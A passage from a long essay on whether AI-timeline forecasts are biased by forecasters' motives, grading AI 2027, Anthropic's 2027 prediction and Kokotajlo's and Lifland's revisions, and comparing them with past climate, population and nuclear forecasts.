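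However, he didn't write the questions for the expert panel, which he joined in August 2025, and he reported his own failures. He had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He had also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year early. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The superforecasters estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

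Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is easy to dismiss, but it is as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone with no stake in the answer could make either mistake.

Forecasters who expected slower change did better on economic questions. Most people, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of the year may also prove too high. A scorer who chose only economic questions could therefore make the people who expected rapid change look much worse.

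AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public website that grades the most prominent predictions about AI, shows how much the choice of forecasts matters. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked one correct, a forecast that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Someone who read only this list would conclude that AI forecasts are mostly hype.

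The site marks a prediction as "missed" whether it came true a few months late or was off by decades. It also looks for attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd looked at how late the leaders were and found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. Both results are consistent with leaders who tend to predict things too early. The results differ mainly in how much they suggest that matters, and a planner can adjust for a year's delay more easily than for a claim that never comes true.

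Sceptics have made public mistakes too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the wave of AI results in mathematics that arrived the following year. Todd notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers for its writers to compare it with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI was moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The parts differed widely:

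| Measure | Scenario | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | Path of a typical run of their model | 1.04 times that pace |

The last figure falls to 0.66 if compared with the faulty graph that the team originally shared. Averaging by category gave an overall figure of 58–66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower, less flattering figure.

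A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that 65% was still too generous, because most of it came from test scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that coding uplift, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of what they had predicted, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Someone from the *AI 2027* side replied that revenue, which shows whether customers find AI useful, had meanwhile overtaken the scenario. The scenario gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by then Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

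In August the forecasters raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the test scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. Using recent data is normal, but an outside grader might have kept those misses in. The forecasters did acknowledge other misses, such as the story's prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

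The scenario came out in April 2025, so an event it places in January 2027 would take 21 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the event should take about 32 months and happen around December 2027. At 90%, it should take about 23 months and happen around March 2027. A delay of two to eleven months is a small error for a scenario that many readers considered absurd.

The forecasters should have expected some delay relative to the scenario in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder. The scenario puts that milestone in early 2027, so reaching it in mid-2030 would mean progressing at about a third of the scenario's pace. Progress so far has been slower than in the scenario, but Lifland's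 median may still have been too late.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that one measure of AI progress was ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. The estimate is uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it covers only one company. But progress would rarely outpace the forecasts of people whose motives had made them expect too much.

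### Anthropic's date

By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These forecasts can't be proved wrong before 2030. Anthropic made a more specific forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

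Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, made Anthropic's prediction testable. It argued that powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, most remote scientific research, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would have failed. Anthropic had not given a probability, so Redwood assumed about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%, mainly because the prediction required much faster progress than existing trends suggested.

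It also worked backwards from March 2027 to a schedule that Anthropic might accept:

| Date | What AI should do by then |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Make research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Make them almost 3 times as fast, and very reliably complete tasks of a day or two |
| September 2026 | Make them about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
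| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Qualify as powerful AI |

Estimates differ on whether Anthropic kept to this schedule. Its staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, ahead of the June target, but people tend to exaggerate such figures. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of only 2 in August. METR's result in May, tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability, fell between the two forecasts. It was well short of the forecast of a day or two, but seven months ahead of the trend Redwood had relied on, which pointed to three hours at the end of 2026.

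The deadline has not passed, and AI has already met part of Amodei's description, which included proving unsolved mathematical theorems. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a little under 50% even for an earlier step, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both forecasts run to the end of 2027, so Anthropic's date may well turn out too early, but by much less than one would have expected from Redwood's 6%.

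If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the date Anthropic forecast, that would be weak evidence that Anthropic had been biased. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the right probability in 2025 was equally likely to be 50%, which is what Redwood took Anthropic to mean, or 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.53, and the reader should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that 50% was right. If it does arrive in time, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.06, or about 8, and the chance that 50% was right rises to 89%.

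Amodei himself used later dates in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

#### Who writes the code

In March 2025, Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood judged that AI had not reached 90% by the September deadline, and AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. The forecast later came closer to being true, and by June 2026 Amodei could write that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies.

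The motive theory predicts this kind of error from the head of a company that sells coding assistants. But Redwood also thought the measure was poor, because people can let AI write a lot of code without getting much more done. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the company's code. An enthusiast can therefore be roughly right about how much code AI writes and still mislead people about how close it is to replacing engineers.

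Company leaders are the only group in these records that consistently tends to name dates that are too early. Money is a plausible cause, since they own the most shares and speak to investors. However, people have graded only a few of their predictions, mostly the famous ones. Nobody has published comparable scores for ordinary employees.

### From test scores to AGI

Scores on these questions can't settle the argument about timelines, because people disagree about whether better test results lead to AGI. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, have disagreed less about how fast AI will improve on tests than about how much those improvements mean. Two people can correctly forecast the same FrontierMath score and still expect AGI decades apart.

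Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, similarly argues that METR's findings at Anthropic give many people with long timelines no reason to change their minds. The findings concern how much AI speeds up AI research. These people accept that AI may speed it up, but think AI will then need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that part of the acceleration came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments, in which case AI accounts for less of it.

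Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a November 2026 discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil about their disagreement. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. Neither thought the gap between their probabilities was huge. The outcome would only weakly favor one forecast over the other, since the likelihood ratio for Kokotajlo's forecast relative to Erdil's would be about 2.5 if the explosion happened and 0.6 if it didn't.

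Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027, which people can check much sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

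## Forecasters who moved their dates later

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later. In between, he published *AI 2027* and became the best-known person predicting AGI soon, so each move to a later date risked embarrassing him. A forecaster who wants AGI to be near would be expected to accept evidence for early dates readily and look for faults in evidence for late ones. Revisions like Kokotajlo's are therefore evidence against motivated reasoning, but how strong that evidence is depends on their size and what prompted them.

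### How a biased forecaster handles bad news

Motivated reasoners rarely ignore strong evidence, but they may discount it. For example, two forecasters might each give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance. Each piece of news favouring an early date has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each piece favouring a late date has a ratio of 1/3. The unbiased forecaster applies every ratio in full, but the biased one gives news favouring a late date half its proper weight, so she multiplies her odds by the square root of 1/3, or about 0.58, instead of 1/3.

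| News favours | Unbiased forecaster | Biased forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 50% | 50% |
| A late date | 25% | 37% |
| An early date | 50% | 63% |
| A late date | 25% | 50% |
| An early date | 50% | 75% |

The evidence cancels out, so the unbiased forecaster ends where she began, but the biased one ends at 75%. The biased forecaster also lengthened her timeline twice, and anyone who noticed only that would have thought she was fair-minded. A better test of bias is whether the same news changed her forecast as much as it changed the forecasts of people with no stake in the answer.

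### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
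| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month. Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough because the group inferred them from the probabilities he entered for 2040 on Metaculus, a forecasting site. His answer in November 2020 concerned a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

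Kokotajlo's median date moved about 20 years earlier during 2020, long before OpenAI hired him. It moved another two years earlier in 2022, when he joined. That second shift is what we would expect if jobs bias forecasts, although he also gained inside information that year and ChatGPT came out. His date then stayed at 2027 for more than two years, so the time he expected to wait fell from four and a half years to two and a half. After the 2025 revisions, it was back up to almost five years.

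Three and a half years is a large revision in twelve months. About one year of it could come from the median moving later simply because time passed without AGI. The other two and a half years are harder to explain except as a response to evidence.

In 2021 Lifland generally assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or selected for them. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests. He attributes his 2024 move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. This unusually candid account is evidence that colleagues can shorten a forecast, but he was still working with those colleagues when he moved his forecast later, from 2031 to 2035.

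### Medians, most likely years and model outputs

The group's published model changed by more than either man's median. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which came out in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. With Lifland's inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 if time horizons accelerate. The group broke down those five years:

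| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various inputs | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the shift came from AI improving more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the rest came from the forecasters correcting or refining their own work. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030. Under the new model, his median for an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was 2032. His forecast therefore moved about two years later, compared with five years for the model's output.

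Most newspapers missed these distinctions. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the group's old *most likely* year with the new model's output. A forecaster's most likely year and her median can be far apart even if she never changes her mind. If she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already, she puts 10% on the first year, 9% on the second and 8.1% on the third. Her most likely year is always the next one, while her median is six and a half years away. A journalist who compared the most likely year in an old article with the median in a new one would report a long delay.

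The same newspapers also presented the default result on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did, so Kokotajlo appeared to have pushed his forecast back much further than he had. The group accepted some blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

The mistake persisted after it was corrected. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. He had actually pushed his median back by about two and a half years after *AI 2027* came out, and had since moved it earlier again. A reader who relied on such reports would credit him with a concession he never made, or take the reported change as proof that he had recanted.

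### Whether evidence forced the delays

Critics can reasonably say that Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline only after the evidence became embarrassing. This fits some of the revisions. Lifland moved his date to 2033 in July 2025, shortly after titotal's critique exposed errors in the model, and he cites the corrections as a reason.

It doesn't fit Kokotajlo's first revision, which he made in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. No outside critic had attacked the scenario yet, and he gave an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic as his main reason. After publication, a reader asked whether impressive new models and METR's latest data had moved him back towards 2027. He replied that he would wait until the summer, and would shorten his timeline if time horizons were clearly accelerating by then. In August he lengthened it instead, whereas someone eager to believe in an early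 date would probably have treated the new models as a reason to shorten it.

In December he went further and trusted the new model over his own intuition. He still felt that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but thought this feeling was probably wrong. He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and expected to revise his forecast in that direction next. Since he could predict the direction, he was apparently giving this information too little weight. If so, he was too slow to accept evidence for an early date, whereas motivated reasoning toward short timelines would have made him too quick to accept it.

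His reported feelings are consistent with this. He wrote in a comment that he was slightly relieved by METR's first graph of time horizons. When he shortened his timeline in November 2026, he wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. These statements appear sincere, but a person who dreads an outcome can still enjoy having predicted it.

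Lengthening a timeline also has rewards, since other forecasters admire people who admit mistakes. Kokotajlo didn't lose much attention by moving his date later, because several national newspapers covered the change. Some of the coverage was mocking or wrong, but it would still have been useful to a group that wanted to stay in the news.

### Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had less at stake in a particular date, also lengthened his timeline in 2025. At the start of the year, his median for AI that fully automates AI research was about January 2032, and later that year it was January 2034. The date by which he saw a 25% chance of such AI moved from July 2028 to July 2030. He posted the figures partly to correct readers who thought he had changed his mind dramatically. He had reconstructed some of the earlier numbers from an old comment, so the size of the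 change is uncertain.

Greenblatt (2025) explained his reasons for the change in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. If they had been right, AI might have succeeded at eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Companies did greatly expand their training, but no very large jump followed.

Yet METR's time horizon was growing faster than before. It had doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Anyone looking for an excuse to keep a short timeline could have cited this acceleration. Greenblatt compared progress with what the fastest scenarios required and moved his date later.

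Greenblatt's two-year shift is only a rough benchmark for the others because his milestone differs from AGI. But over the same period, Kokotajlo's median moved later by three and a half years and Lifland's by two and a half, so neither seems to have resisted evidence for later dates more than Greenblatt did. All three work in AI safety and influence each other, so they could share a bias that this comparison would not reveal.

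In April 2026 Greenblatt initially wrote that his views lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he decided that he was close to Lifland, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If an hour's thought can move a median by a year, a published revision of the same size is weak evidence of a forecaster's motives.

### The reversal in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited newly tested models and a faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months, and Lifland thought every four and a half months, compared with five and a half before.

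Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months (log<sub>2</sub> 3 × 4). A motive could have influenced how impressed he was. But Lifland's date moved about as far, and the group reported no such change to the time horizon he required.

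In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. It also began basing its forecasts on the assumption that AI would advance as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. This makes comparisons with earlier forecasts less reliable, because anyone who had previously allowed for such a slowdown would get an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

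The largest change came in November, when Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November forecast roughly returned him to his dates from before the delays, while Lifland's dates became much earlier than any he had given before.

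They relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forecasters used this figure to derive their 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. But 凤凰网 notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be negligible.

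Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The forecasters published their update only five days after the report, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. A critic could say they accepted the evidence eagerly, as motivated reasoning predicts. However, even their most aggressive model had made a speed-up this large very unlikely, so seeing one should move their forecast a long way. Their methods gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The latest date came from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity, although critics would expect those reports to be the most inflated input.

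Kokotajlo had also said in advance what would change his mind. In December 2025 he wrote that he would treat fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for longer ones. Committing to such a rule makes it harder for a forecaster to explain away unwelcome results. By July, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was already more than three times the combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.

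### Sceptics who shortened their timelines

The reversal in 2026 looks less suspicious because not everyone who shortened their timelines had a stake in early AGI. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, had argued for a year and a half that AI models' inability to learn on the job was holding them back. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

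Patel had to abandon a position he was known for, and some of his audience objected. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered a reader who asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. So forecasters can be ridiculed for shortening their timelines too. But he also had something to gain, because dramatic predictions attract listeners. He did not reach his view independently. He relied partly on the same METR report, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay.

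In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The best model measured at the time could manage about five hours. Less than two months later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But her forecast seemed too low even though she had already raised it above the long-run trend to allow for faster progress.

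Mowshowitz thought many people who shortened their timelines in November were making up for earlier failures to update. He asked what they had expected METR to find, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. If he is right, these people had been too reluctant to accept evidence for early dates. He also worried that some were now overreacting.

Karthik Tadepalli published an explainer that largely endorsed the findings of METR's report. By 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position and argued that people were updating too quickly. Prominent forecasters were moving the other way at the time, so a wish to agree with them can't explain his change of mind.

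## How advocates' forecasts fared on climate, population and nuclear war

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say how far off Kokotajlo's or Lifland's dates are. But many of the dates predicted by climate scientists, environmental campaigners and opponents of nuclear weapons have passed. These groups also warned of disasters they hoped to prevent, and they needed money and attention as much as AI safety groups do. If they usually predicted disaster too soon, that would be a reason to suspect the same of people who fear AI.

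### Climate models

Climate sceptics accused scientists of exaggerating global warming to win media coverage and research money, as Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues recount in *Climate change prediction* (2013). Jessica Taylor later made nearly the same accusation about AI timelines.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared old projections with the warming that followed. It covered 14 projections from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, plus those in the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. The main count excluded the IPCC's 2007 report because ten years of data were too few to judge it. Of the 17 projections, 10 matched observed warming within the margin of error, four predicted too much warming and three too little.

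A projection can fail because the modeller misunderstood the climate or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these errors by calculating how much warming each model produced for a given *forcing*, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance. If $\Delta T$ is the warming and $\Delta F$ the increase in forcing from human activity, in watts per square metre, the warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide is

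$$3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

because a doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. Two of the other three were too sensitive and one was not sensitive enough.

Critics most often attack the projection that James Hansen of NASA, who later became a prominent campaigner, presented to Congress in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated warming by about 54%, but forcing in that scenario also rose 27% faster than it did in reality. Adjusting for this leaves an overestimate of about 21% (1.54 ÷ 1.27), which is within the margin of error. Hansen had overestimated methane and halocarbons in particular. Part of his forecast was too high because governments had agreed in 1987 to restrict many halocarbons after other scientists warned that they destroy ozone.

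Sceptics also quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider as saying that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". In the full passage, he was describing a conflict between being effective and being honest, and hoped scientists could be both. He had co-written two of the 17 projections. The 1971 projection underestimated warming even after the correction for forcing, while the 1981 one overestimated it only before the correction.

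#### Erring toward caution

Brysse and colleagues go further and argue that climate scientists tend to underestimate, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had predicted. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the IPCC had no reliable way to model. Some scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

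One of their cases shows why a scientist might prefer to be too cautious. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large hole might open in the Arctic ozone layer that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so no hole formed, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman promised that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A hole comparable to some in the Antarctic did form in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

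Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. The same pressure to understate risks may lead some AI forecasters to announce later dates than they believe.

The evidence that climate forecasts are generally biased toward caution is weaker than the evidence that they are not alarmist. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite use the same sea-level data, and Oreskes, a co-author, had a stake in the answer because she had co-written a book attacking climate sceptics. The first IPCC report projected more warming than occurred. Hausfather and colleagues found no consistent error in either direction in temperature projections.

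### Campaigners' deadlines

Public warnings with dates have done much worse. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) studied forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. They found 79, and all 48 whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university.

Forecasts made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, compared with 21 years for those made after 2000. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar preference for dates about twenty years ahead in old predictions about AI.

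Rode and Fischbeck also found that the public was more likely to see the overconfident forecasts, because forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty about the date had more search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half. A person who learned about climate change from the most visible predictions would therefore have heard more from non-scientists than from scientists.

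At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, Al Gore, the former US vice-president, cited a 75% chance that the Arctic Ocean would be almost free of ice in some summer months within five to seven years. The scientist he credited with the figure said he did not know where it came from. Seven years later, millions of square kilometres of ice still survived each summer. Climate models of the time erred in the other direction, underestimating how fast the ice would melt.

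Some of the 48 failures are less clear than they look. Rode said that the future King Charles III had repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act by a certain date, and had set a new date when the old one passed. But these dates were deadlines for action, and if the last chance to save an ecosystem passed in 2017, the collapse might not come until 2060. Moving the deadline is still a bad sign, because someone who believed the first one should have said, once it passed, that it was too late.

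### Ehrlich's famines

The best-known failed forecast by an advocate is Paul Ehrlich's. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, wrote in 1967 that vast famines would come "between 1970 and 1985", according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. *The Population Bomb*, the book that made him famous the next year, was more precise and more certain. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that no crash programme could now prevent it.

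His view had mainstream support. In 1965 *The New Republic* had announced that the famine had begun, and the American ambassador to India had warned the Senate of a colossal catastrophe.

Ehrlich predicted a huge increase in famine deaths, but they fell. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people. The Genetic Literacy Project cites figures showing that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. Most of the 1960s deaths were in China's famine of 1959–61, before Ehrlich made his forecast, so the comparison overstates the decline that followed it.

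Ehrlich was right about how many people there would be but wrong to assume that farmers could not feed them. In 1968 the United Nations projected a world population of 4.46 billion for 1980, and the actual figure was 4.44 billion, according to Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023). New varieties of wheat and rice were already spreading when Ehrlich's book came out, and India's wheat harvest more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Fischbeck sees the same weakness in climate warnings. Scientists may be right that the sea will rise, but whether a city floods also depends on what its people build.

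Ehrlich was probably sincere. The *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* reports that he and his wife had only one child although they would have loved two. It also reports that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that he expressed no regret. Those policies are evidence against the claim that an early warning is harmless if it proves wrong.

#### The bet with Simon

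The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. If the inflation-adjusted total price was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper. Simon received a cheque for $576.07, according to *The Bet*, a review by Weeks (2014) of a book about the wager.

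Ehrlich insisted the bet meant nothing, according to a column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. He compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive, but said he worried more about the planet's ability to absorb damage. A motivated reasoner might react this way, by shifting to a claim the bet did not test. But Ehrlich also had a point, because the price of tin is weak evidence about whether people will starve.

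Ehrlich was also unlucky in his decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998:

| Length of bet | Periods | Ehrlich would have won | His average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99 | 61.6% | 12.8% |
| 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 15.0% |

Of the 99 ten-year periods, 1980 to 1990 was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. But the periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. A price boom in 2007, for example, affects every ten-year bet that ends soon after it. In an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five of ten separate decades in the twentieth century.

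The winner also depends on how people measure scarcity. Hannah Ritchie found that the inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals were not much different in 2022 from 1900, according to Econlib's summary of her analysis. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Luck or insight?* instead measures how long people must work to buy the metals, and finds that they became more abundant by 1.75% a year. The institute is a free-market think tank and would like Simon to be right. Its measure is still a sensible way to judge whether people are running out of something, but it isn't what the two men bet on.

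### The United Nations and the doomsday curve

Professional demographers at the United Nations had a much better forecasting record than Ehrlich. Our World in Data found that most of their population projections since 1968 were within 1–2% of the latest estimates, and that none was off by more than 5%. The US National Academies had earlier found errors of 1–7% in projections for 2000, with the largest error in the 1968 projection. The findings differ partly because the UN has since raised its estimate of the 2000 population.

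These totals were more accurate than the figures that made them up. In Europe, the UN expected too many children and too few old people, and the errors partly cancelled out. Projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%, partly because many countries had poor census records. Long-range projections are still unreliable too. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and continued growth after that, but in 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s.

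The UN's demographers work from births, deaths and ages. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues tried fitting a curve to past population totals instead. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, revisited their forecast a month before the date. They had noticed that the population was taking less and less time to double, and their formula, in which $t$ is the year, was

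$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

This becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The paper was partly tongue-in-cheek, but the curve performed well for decades:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The real population exceeded the forecast for thirty years, so someone checking in 1990 would have found the forecast slightly too low. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, when women began having fewer children, and the slowdown took decades to show up in the total population.

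The accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* model has the same mathematical form and also reaches infinity on a particular date. The comparison is not entirely fair, because an infinite population is impossible, while an AI that can do coding tasks of any length may be possible. But the table shows that a few years of data matching an accelerating curve is little evidence that the curve will hold as that date approaches. A forecaster would learn more by watching whatever drives the curve, as demographers watch birth rates.

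### Nuclear war and the spread of the bomb

Forecasts about nuclear weapons are harder to score because they concern single events. The three best-known forecasts were too pessimistic, judging only by what happened.

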